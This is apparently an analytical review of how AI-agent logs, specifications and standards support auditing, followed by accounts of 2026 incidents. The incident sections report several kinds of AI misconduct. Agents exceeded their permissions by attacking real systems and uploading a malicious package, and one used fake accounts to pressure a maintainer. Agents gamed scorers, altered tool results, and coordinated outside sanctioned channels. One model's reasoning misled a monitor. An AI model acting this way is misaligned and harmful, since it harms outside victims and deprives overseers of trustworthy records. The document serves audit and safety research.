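A second writer is useful only if it is independent. A company that runs both the harness and the ledger can falsify both, and a service can issue false receipts to help the company running the agent. The model's provider may have another copy of the ledger's model traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and all matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though these also matched. The provider has no record of local processes and files, so an auditor still has to trust the company for that part of the ledger.

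The computing overhead is modest. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, mostly because two harnesses rewrite their entire log at every step and the team kept each version. Without these duplicates, the ledger would take up 1.08 times as much space as the logs.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because the ledger is a second copy of every prompt and reply, including any customer data or source code in them. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. This protects the other events only if the company can choose which keys to disclose. A court that obtained the key for a batch could read every event in it.

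Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second writer keep only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on who can see them and for how long. For the rule about deletions, those fields could be the folder, the time and an identifier linking the deletion to its approval. Such a record would reveal an unapproved deletion that the harness left out of its log, but not a message that the harness had rewritten. Detecting a rewritten message requires the full text, as in *Hearsay*.

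## Logging specifications and the violations each makes detectable

Most companies adopt a published specification for their agents' logs so that one program can read the logs of many products. The choice of specification largely determines which violations a reader can detect later. The available specifications come from engineers who debug software, security analysts, and researchers who check policies, and each group left out fields that the others need.

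### What the specifications record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes the data programs export about themselves. Its *Gen AI* lists the fields for generative AI, which include the chat history and each tool call's name, arguments and result. These are enough to check a limit on transfers. But the project warns that these fields may contain sensitive information, and according to TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, programs leave such content out by default. No field records an approval, so a user's "Yes" can only appear as text in the chat history. TinyFish also points out that the agent identifier shows which software ran, but not who authorized it to act. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions that define these fields to a separate repository. There, according to TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, they also cover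 memory operations and planning but still have the status "Development".

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security products a common format for events. *Future Proofing the Foundation for AI Ready Security Operations* describes the optional AI fields added in version 1.8.0 in March 2026, which record the model, the number of tokens and the role of each participant in a conversation. In the edition lmodel publishes, these fields can accompany events about API calls, data stores and processes. An analyst can then see which model was behind a database deletion, but the new fields don't record whether the deletion was approved. *Extend OCSF*, a proposal from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, would record delegation with the AI agent as the actor and "task_delegation" as the operation.

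Mishra and Sharad designed their Common Information Model (CIM) for agents with overlapping delegations. It has four requirements:

- **R1:** Every event carries the identifier of a delegation, which can outlast any one session.
- **R2:** The log keeps authority separate from causation, because one delegation can produce several unconnected traces and one trace can contain actions under several delegations.
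- **R3:** Each new delegation links back to the one it came from, so an investigator can find everything that sub-agents did under the original permission.
- **R4:** All tools share one vocabulary for actions and resources, so that "edit" in one tool and "update" in another both count as "write".

Mishra and Sharad judge that ordinary audit logs and traces don't fully meet any of the four. CIM itself requires only seven fields: the time, an event identifier, the delegation, the user who issued it, the agent, the tool and the type of action. The resource is optional, so a company that records only the required fields gets the ambiguous log of the two-folder example, in which an approval for folder $x$ seems to cover the deletion of folder $y$. The link to a parent delegation is also optional, although R3 depends on it whenever a sub-agent gets its own delegation.

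Kekatos and colleagues based their log schema on the policies they had been unable to test on recorded runs. It has twelve fields per event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and trust domain. The source and trust domain matter because an attacker can write text that ends up in the log. In one test, the researchers planted a line that made the attacker's account look like a known payee. Their payee rule then missed 94% of the 403 banking runs it had previously flagged. When the rule accepted only account numbers returned by a lookup the agent itself had made, the planted line never prevented detection.

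The twelve fields have no obvious place for an amount, so detecting violations of even a simple rule like "no transfer above 1,000 euros" requires a thirteenth field, unless the log gives the account balance before and after the transfer. Kekatos and colleagues argue that the fields are easy to record because the harness has all of them when it calls a tool. It does have the time and the session then, but it often has to query another system to get the state before the call, and it can record the state afterwards only once the call has finished.

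The other two specifications are drafts published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) proposes an event format for finding out why agents fail. Each event has a time, a sequence number, an actor, a type and a status. Arguments and results are optional, and a log can contain references to them instead of their text. A label on each reference shows whether the evidence was observed, reported by the agent or derived from other evidence. The draft is an individual proposal that expires in January 2027, and Pei doesn't claim that any two products can exchange logs in this format yet.

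The other draft has more backing. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how agents should identify themselves and get permission to use services. An IETF working group adopted their draft, which in September 2026 became the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). The July text, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), requires a tamper-evident log with seven minimum items:

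- the agent
- the person or system it acts for
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the decision on it
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any risk assessment behind the decision
- later revocations

Zhao and colleagues, who examined the September version, note that the minimum still doesn't include arguments such as the recipient of an email.

AIMS is stricter about approvals. The agent may accept a user's click on "Yes" in its own interface only if the click is tied to a grant from the authorization server, for example through a request that the server sends to the user's phone. According to the draft, the protocol it suggests for this isn't a good fit for confirmations in the middle of a task.

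### Fields and the violations they expose

The table compares the six specifications. The OCSF column covers the AI fields, plus each event's time and reporting product. The AIMS column covers the minimum log.

| Information | OpenTelemetry | OCSF | CIM | Twelve fields | Pei's draft | AIMS | Violation it helps detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Optional | Depends on event | Resource and recipient, optional | Object and recipient | Optional reference | No | Transfer above a limit (action-local) |
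| Approval tied to arguments | No | No | No | Approval identifier | No | Decision, without arguments | Deletion without a matching approval (relational) |
| Refusal by a person | No | No | No | No | General event for human decisions | As an authorization decision | Action after a person said no (relational) |
| Refusal by the agent | In message text | No | No | No | In message text, by reference | No | Valid request declined |
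| Delegation | No | By extension | Yes | No | Optional | Person or system represented | Action outside its delegation (relational) |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Export too long after consent (metric) |
| State before and after | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Change that went further than allowed |
| Writer of the log | Not specified | Reporting product | Gateway | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Unlogged action, if the writer is independent |

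All six specifications record time, but timestamps alone aren't enough to check timed policies. To find an export made more than 24 hours after consent, a reader also needs an entry for the consent. Only the twelve-field schema and AIMS provide a structured place for that entry, and an AIMS log might record consent to exports in general when the policy requires consent to the specific export.

Combining specifications helps only if their log entries can be matched and contain the details the policy covers. Suppose a person must approve every payment, including the payee and the amount. An OpenTelemetry log with content capture enabled shows that the agent paid 900 euros to a supplier, and an AIMS log shows that the authorization server allowed a payment. A reader can match the two entries if they share an identifier, but cannot tell whether the person agreed to 900 euros or to 90 unless the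 grant names the amount.

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes an addition to AIMS that would settle this. Before the agent sends a request, the system signs a record containing a fingerprint of the request's exact bytes. A second record contains a fingerprint of what the agent actually sent. If the two match, nobody changed the amount after authorization. A policy could also require a person's approval or limit the amount, and matching fingerprints don't show whether either condition was met.

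A log can also lose the order of events when several programs write to it, as in the example of approval after the fact. The sequence number in Pei's format orders events only within a single actor. Links from each event to the events that caused it would solve this, but they are optional. When they are present, Pei gives them priority over clock times.

Only CIM specifies who writes the log. Its gateway sits between the agent and the tools, creates the delegation identifiers itself and treats anything the agent adds as an unverified hint. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it "unbound" instead of leaving the field empty, so a reader can tell a missing permission from a missing entry.

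CIM doesn't record calls that bypass the gateway. Mishra and Sharad suggest that investigators look for tools in the company's inventory that produced no events. But a tool the agent never used also produces no events, so this check works only if the network forces all traffic through the gateway.

### Events that tool-call logs miss

An agent's behavior can depend on changes that involve no tool call, such as context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the harness replaces older messages with a summary, which a model usually writes. If the summary omits the user's instruction never to touch the `backups` folder, the agent may later delete the folder. A log of tool calls records the deletion but doesn't show that the instruction had been dropped from the model's context.

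Compaction can also destroy evidence. Suppose the user typed "Yes, but only the 2024 files", and the harness saves only the shortened conversation, in which the summary reads "User approved the deletion". The log then contains the model's account of the approval, without the restriction. A harness can avoid this by keeping the original messages, logging each compaction as an event, and marking the summary as written by a model.

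Tool-call logs can also miss violations that span runs when an agent has persistent memory. For example, an agent reads a confidential report on Monday and saves a sales figure to its memory. On Friday, in a new run, it retrieves the figure and emails it to a partner firm. If the harness handles memory separately from tool calls, neither run's tool calls look wrong, because the agent reads the report in one run and sends the email in the other. A log that records both memory operations, with an identifier for the saved item, lets a reader follow the figure from the report to the email.

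Pei's draft has event types for reading and writing memory, revising a plan, handing over a task, and saving or restoring a checkpoint (a saved state of the run). Restoring a checkpoint can matter for compliance because, if the checkpoint predates a user's withdrawal of a permission, the agent may continue as if it still had that permission. The draft has no event type for compaction, but it requires systems that collect events to keep types they don't recognize, so a harness can add one. Approvals and refusals by a person would both be recorded as "human.intervention", and a reader would need further fields to tell them apart.

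Permissions can also change because of events outside the run, such as an administrator revoking access. Another IETF draft, on an audit architecture for agents, notes that existing mechanisms don't consistently represent these changes, delegation, or the user's intent. AIMS partly fills this gap by requiring log entries for revocations and their causes.

### The five dimensions of *Auditable Agents*

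*Auditable Agents* (April 2026), by Nian and colleagues, provides a way to judge a whole logging system. They describe the result of an audit as

$$V=(s,c,\nu,r,\sigma),$$

where $s$ is the action, $c$ its context, $\nu$ the verdict on compliance, $r$ whoever was responsible and $\sigma$ the protection of the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the system.

| Dimension | Question it answers | Example of a failure |
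|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database query but not its text |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits a blocked first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names a sub-agent but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An employee can edit old entries unnoticed |

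A system counts as auditable if it reaches the threshold for every dimension, so a perfect score on one can't make up for a failure on another. The deployer chooses the thresholds, so "auditable" means little until the deployer publishes them along with its list of policies.

Nian and colleagues cite an automated scan of the source code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, to show how far current practice falls short. The scan reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The findings don't directly measure what the projects log, but Nian and colleagues argue that insecure software is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible for tampering but less so for missing fields, because a tool can accept dangerous input and still log every call in full.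 The *Hearsay* audit of 16 frameworks is stronger evidence that current practice falls short, because it examined the logs themselves.

Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it runs. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to approve, and it signs a record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Models usually take between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice. Waiting for a person's approval takes much longer, and looking up permissions in another system might too.

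Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, but this doesn't show how it would do against someone trying to get around it. It wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a coding session with 65 tool calls, the average in the study of agents' closing reports, would have almost one wrongly stopped call.

If logs are missing, investigators can sometimes reconstruct part of what happened from the agents' output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that someone with the key can tell which agent wrote each passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in teams of four to six agents. But the company has to set this up in advance, and identifying the agent that wrote a passage doesn't show whether anyone approved a deletion.

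### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The EU postponed this duty in an amendment of 8 July 2026. Zhao and colleagues report that it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to, so an agent that tidies a company's files may well fall outside the duty.

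Two standards could make the requirement more specific. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the formal vote on its final draft on 28 August 2026. In late September, the European standards bodies listed their own logging standard, prEN 18229-1, as under approval.

Zhao and colleagues mainly criticize Article 12 for not specifying which records would settle a particular claim about a system, or who should write them. For example, one log of an agent that manages files might contain only the time and name of every tool call, while another also contains the folder, the approval and an identifier that links them. Both logs record events automatically, but only the second can reveal an unapproved deletion. Article 12 also leaves open whether the harness may be the only writer.

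Human oversight raises a similar problem. Article 14 of the Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. An approval log can't show whether they can do either, though its timestamps may give reason for doubt, for example if one account approved 500 actions within ten minutes.

Zhao and colleagues want standards to require a named second writer for every kind of consequential action, and minimum fields that link an approval to the exact arguments. Until standards require these, a company can comply with a general duty to keep logs and still be unable to answer an auditor's question.

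### The case for recording less

Every field added to a log has drawbacks, and the largest is usually the risk to privacy. An agent's log can contain customers' messages, passwords, source code and medical details in one place, where a thief or a curious employee can find them. Pei recommends storing sensitive content separately, under access controls, with only a reference and a hash in the log. But a hash can still reveal the content, because anyone who suspects that a hashed field contains a salary can hash every plausible salary and look for a match.

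Structured fields take little storage. In Mishra and Sharad's test, CIM's extra fields increased the size of an event from 341 to 588 bytes, adding about 250 megabytes per million events. The increase is small because CIM leaves out prompts and file contents, which can be many times larger.

Companies often save money by keeping only a sample of their logs, which can do more damage than leaving out a field. Sampling can make a compliant run look like a violation by dropping an approval but keeping the deletion, or hide a violation by dropping the deletion itself. Pei warns that sampling can destroy evidence and lists events to keep whenever any part of a session is kept, including handovers, failed checks and recovery attempts. The list omits ordinary tool calls and human decisions, both of which are needed to check for unapproved deletions. Pei also suggests deciding what to keep after the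 run, once an anomaly or failure has occurred. That suits debugging, but it can discard the evidence when an agent breaks a rule while completing its task successfully.

The best reply to the demand for smaller logs is that the policies determine what a company has to record. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to check policy $\pi$. To check every policy in a collection $\Pi$, the log needs at least

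$$F_{\min}=\bigcup_{\pi\in\Pi}F_\pi.$$

Suppose a company has three policies: no transfer above 1,000 euros, no deletion without approval, and no export more than 24 hours after consent. The log must record the amount of each transfer, the folder and approval identifier for each deletion, the times of exports and consents, and a link between each export and its consent. It doesn't need the text of any message. These fields are necessary but not sufficient, because the log must also be complete and accurate.

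More than one minimal logging specification may make a violation detectable. A company that doesn't want to keep approvals in the agent's log can have a reconciliation job compare deletions with a separate register of approvals and record only the mismatches. For the transfer limit, the log needs only one bit recording whether the amount was above 1,000 euros. This protects the customer's privacy better than recording the amount, but if the company later lowers the limit to 500 euros, it can't check earlier transfers against the new limit.

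The main weakness of recording only what current policies require is that companies write some policies after an incident, and the log may lack the fields needed to check them. One compromise is to keep the minimum fields for a long time and the full content, encrypted, for a shorter time. The shorter period should be at least as long as it usually takes to discover a problem. If customers typically dispute a payment within 60 days, deleting the messages after 30 days leaves many disputes undetermined.

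Policies about meaning, such as a ban on unsafe medical advice, fit this approach least well. A company with such a rule has to keep some of its most sensitive text, at least until a person or model has reviewed it. If it then deletes the text and stores only the verdict, nobody can later check whether the reviewer was right.

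## What incident investigators could establish from logs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each disclosed that agents had attacked real systems or people during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model running without some of the safeguards of released models tries to break into a practice target. The investigators had more information than most auditors do, because the transcripts contained the model's written reasoning (the text it produces before acting) as well as its tool calls and their results. They needed to know whether an act had occurred, whether it was forbidden, and what the agent took to be true when it acted, and they could answer some of these questions from the records much better than others.

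### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. Two staff members of the nonprofit AI evaluator METR and a contractor from the safety organization Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the investigation's terms and limited its scope to the week of the attack, although the agents' activity went back two months.

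Investigators could count messages and actions from the logs without a theory of what the agents were thinking. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Some findings came from much less data. In a sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. If the sample was random, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

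Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had cooperated in the attack, because a manual analysis was "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected one. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three investigators, said a more common problem was that the agents' reasoning often swayed the models analyzing it. Models that are swayed this way can still count messages correctly, but they judge motives poorly.

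Parts of the record were also false. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, with tool results altered by the agents. Auditors usually trust a tool result more than an agent's own account, but that trust is misplaced if the agent can change the output before the harness records it. A second writer's record of the same action could reveal such a change, but a hash chain could not. The 7% includes only transcripts in which the investigators recognized alterations.

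Whether the acts were forbidden depended on the design of the test. OpenAI knew it had not authorized the message board or the attack, but someone who had only the tool calls would have had to learn this from OpenAI.

The evidence of what the agents believed is their messages and written reasoning. According to Shivam, many believed that their assigned tasks were impossible and therefore looked for ways to make the automated scorer accept invalid solutions. One agent wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently let other agents persuade it. The transcript shows that the agent wrote this sentence, but it is weaker evidence that the sentence explains what the agent did next.

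### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic also had trouble establishing motives, but it could run the models again. On July 30, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and it later found a fourth. It published its full analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September 2026. In all four incidents, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

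The transcripts recorded the models' actions and the replies from outside systems, so there was little doubt about what had happened. They showed less clearly what was forbidden, because none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. A monitor checking for contact with prohibited systems would have had no list to check against. The acts were violations because the systems' owners had not agreed to them, but that fact, like the restriction on the onboarding folder, was not in the transcripts.

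In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In their reasoning, the models regularly described the internet as simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The transcript is consistent with two explanations. The model may have mistakenly believed it was in a simulation and would have stopped if it had known otherwise, or it may have continued anyway and talked about a simulation only to justify what it was doing.

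Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognize evidence that a system was real. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, without the surrounding transcript, and asked whether the output indicated a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion for about 1% of its actions. Some of this difference probably comes from asking directly, since the original reasoning did not address the question for 27% of actions. But for another 72%, it described the output as part of a simulation.

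### Replaying a run with one fact changed

A replay can test explanations that the original log leaves open. The investigator cuts the transcript at a chosen point, changes one piece of information, and has the model continue from there many times. Another model supplies the tool results, so the replays don't affect real systems. A grader counts how often the model still takes the action in question, and the investigator compares that rate with the rate in replays of the unchanged transcript. If a mistaken belief caused the action, correcting the belief should make the action less frequent.

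For Mythos 5, Anthropic started the replays just before the model committed to the upload. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model's output described it as real or possibly real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the model would have stopped if it had suspected the internet was real.

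When the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of the permitted scope also helped, but less so after a few turns. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three turns since.

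The same method produced a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that the company was real. The table shows how often the model still engaged the company's site after each change.

| Change to the transcript | Replays that engaged the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 67% |
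| Notice from the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Note to the model that access is prohibited | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect, but evidence that the model lacked permission had a large effect. Most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have acted on the assumption that it was authorized, which it almost never questioned in its reasoning. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that it did not.

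A single log can mislead investigators about how a model usually behaves. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, attacked several outside systems, then recognized the name of a real company and stopped. In replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so someone who read only the original transcript would probably overestimate how reliably it stops when it realizes a target is real. Recognizing the company did make the model more likely to stop, since it never stopped within ten actions when the transcript named a fictional company instead. Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped later, if each further action gave it another chance to do so.

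### The fake accounts and the real maintainer

UK AISI's case also involved Mythos 5. During a test in July 2026, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. The test allowed access to the open internet, so a log entry showing contact with an outside website did not prove a violation. To identify the violation, a reader of the log also had to know that the maintainer was not part of the test.

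The model had called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the attack depended on this. They made up to 16 edits to the run's compaction summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate replays, they instead asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

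After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed replay, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

The model's statements about simulated people thus explain the attack poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues call its reasoning "motivated", partly because every justification they classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants.

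One weakness of their comparison of words and actions is that a model answering a question is in a different situation from one in the middle of a task. The results also depend on how the question is worded. Five other models also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people, but when the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two others showed a clear gap between answers and behavior.

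Anthropic replayed the incident independently. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The attack was therefore typical of Mythos 5 in that situation, which investigators could not have established from a single transcript.

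### The weaknesses of replays

A replay is a simulation, so a model that identifies it as a simulation is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of their replays for this reason. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet. Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5 in these scenarios, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the improvement may be partly an effect of the test.

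Replays also start from a transcript full of earlier misconduct, and a model may just continue that pattern. They measure what a model tends to do over many continuations, but they cannot show what it took to be true during the original run, which limits what anyone can infer about intent.

To make replays possible, a company has to keep the full text in the model's context at the chosen point, including any compaction summary, and not just a list of tool calls. It also needs access to the same version of the model. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident, so anyone can check its reading of the log. But Kumari notes that the model is available only to selected organizations, so few outsiders can repeat the replays.

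### When written reasoning misleads a monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

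Real readers can do worse with more information, although an ideal reader never would. But removing the reasoning can also cause a monitor to miss violations. The same monitor caught the internal research model, and would probably have missed it if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. A company can run the monitor on each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This roughly doubles the cost of monitoring and adds false alarms.

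### Incidents that nobody noticed

All these cases come from cybersecurity tests in which the agents had instructions to attack something. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence on whether their findings apply elsewhere, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The investigators also had access to transcripts, written reasoning and models that a customer or victim would rarely get. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. That would make the published cases a less selective sample, but it would not reveal incidents the companies had missed.

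According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the incident on July 28 when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and only then looked into what the agents had done. Anthropic searched transcripts instead. Its first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. One of these transcripts contained the fourth incident, which happened in January and was found in August while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR.

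Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Finding these four again is a weak test of the search, because a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude also would not have reviewed any incident whose transcript showed no sign of internet access.

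Anthropic's coverage had gaps, and in October 2026 METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents. None of these investigations gives a rate of undetected incidents. A company could estimate how many its own search misses by planting transcripts of many kinds of known violations among the ones it scans. The estimate would cover only the kinds of violation the company had thought to plant.

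## What a detectability result certifies

A proof that violations are detectable covers future runs as well as past ones, as long as its assumptions about the agent and the log remain true, while a search through past transcripts covers only runs that took place. But the proof shows only that the log would expose every violation, so a company can have such a log and still not know whether any violations occurred.

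### The form of the certificate

Every detectability result certifies that, given a particular set $R$ of possible runs, log map and policy, the log proves each violation within $D$ further events. This is the definition of diagnosability with its assumptions stated. In the example of the agent with two folders, Log 3 records the folder for each approval and deletion, and meets this condition with $D=0$.

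Ruling out more runs or adding a field to the log cannot invalidate the certificate, because either change can only reduce the set of possible runs that fit a given log. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* proves a similar result for its monitors, that stronger assumptions and more precise observations never turn a definite verdict into "unknown". Allowing more runs, removing a field from the log, or adopting a new policy can invalidate the certificate.

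| Change | Effect | Violation the log no longer proves |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets an archiving tool that erases folders, which the log records as "work" | More possible runs | Erasing $y$ without approval |
| A software update drops folder names from approval entries | Less informative log | Deleting $y$ after an approval for $x$ |
| The policy now requires a manager's approval | Different violations | Deleting $y$ after a colleague's approval |
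| A new model deletes folders through the shell, which the log records as "work" | More possible runs | Deleting $y$ through the shell without approval |

Relaxing a policy can reduce detectability as much as tightening it can. Suppose a company forbids all deletions, and its log records deletions without folder names. Every "delete" entry then proves a violation. If the company later permits the agent to delete $x$, a "delete" entry may record a permitted deletion, so it no longer proves a violation by itself.

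A model update invalidates the certificate only if $R$ depended on the old model's observed behavior. If engineers left shell deletions out of $R$ because the old model had never made any, they need a new proof. The certificate remains valid if they left them out because a gateway blocks shell deletions, since the new model cannot make them either.

Sometimes the log reveals that an assumption has failed. For this case, the same paper adds a fourth verdict, "out of model". Let $C(\ell)$ be the set of possible runs that leave the log $\ell$, and $V$ the set of runs that contain a violation. For the question of whether the agent has broken the policy so far, the verdicts are

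$$\text{verdict}(\ell)=\begin{cases}\text{out of model} & \text{if } C(\ell)=\emptyset,\\ \text{violation} & \text{if } C(\ell)\neq\emptyset \text{ and } C(\ell)\subseteq V,\\ \text{compliant} & \text{if } C(\ell)\neq\emptyset \text{ and } C(\ell)\cap V=\emptyset,\\ \text{undetermined} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Without the first line and the conditions $C(\ell)\neq\emptyset$, the definition would treat a log that no possible run can leave as proof of both a violation and compliance, since the empty set is a subset of every set. In the model with one folder, "approve, delete, delete" is such a log, because the agent cannot delete the same folder twice. Perhaps someone restored the folder in between, which the model does not allow for. A reader who gets this verdict should also revisit earlier ones, because they relied on the same model. However, all four changes in the table can leave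 logs that look ordinary, so a company cannot rely on the log to show that its certificate no longer holds.

The log map can also change from one moment to the next if the harness sometimes fails to write an entry. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (Dong, Yin and Li, 2022) studies the equivalent problem in machines. An engineer writes a temporal-logic formula that describes how the sensors may fail, and the certificate holds only while the sensors satisfy it. If a harness can lose any number of approval entries, "delete $y$" never proves a violation, because the entry for its approval may have been lost. If the harness never loses more than two entries in a row, it can write each entry three times, and at least one copy will survive. An outage that loses an hour of entries breaks this assumption, so the certificate does not cover that hour.

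### From "detectable" to "none occurred"

A company needs only the certificate to claim that its log makes unapproved deletions in March detectable. Bollig proves that the certificate guarantees that a correct detector exists, but someone may still need to write it.

Claiming that a program detects violations requires evidence about the program itself. The first script that Kekatos and colleagues used treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval, a mistake that would make it miss violations even with a perfect log. A program may also catch most violations in practice even though the log does not qualify for a detectability certificate.

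"Our program found none" describes the result of one search and is true even if the program never received half of the logs. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained an incident.

To conclude from this that no violation occurred, the company needs a valid certificate for the whole of March, a complete and accurate log, and a correct program that read all of it. Even then, the conclusion doesn't cover the last $D$ events, because a violation among them may not have shown up yet.

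### Settling the claim before reading the log

Zhao and colleagues start from claims that companies make about their agents, and ask what would make such a claim checkable. They call a claim auditable if it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
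- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "our agent is safe" is too vague to check against a log. So is "a person approves every external email", a claim from an invented example in which a firm's agent summarizes documents and emails them. A checkable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires a grant from the firm's authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and a grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf does not count. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient.

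The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts batch approval. It relies on a log written by the agent, a record of grants kept by the authorization server, and a record of deliveries kept by the mail gateway.

If the firm could choose these details after seeing the logs, it could probably find a version of the claim that passes. Suppose the logs contain one email that a user confirmed in the agent's chat window but the server has no grant for it. The firm could count chat confirmations as approvals, start the period a day later, or apply an older version of the policy. Each choice might be defensible if made in advance, but afterwards the firm already knows which verdict it will produce. The insurance scheme of Hua and colleagues prevents this by publishing hashes of each promise's rule and settings on a blockchain before users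 start using the agent. A provider that wants to change either must register a new promise.

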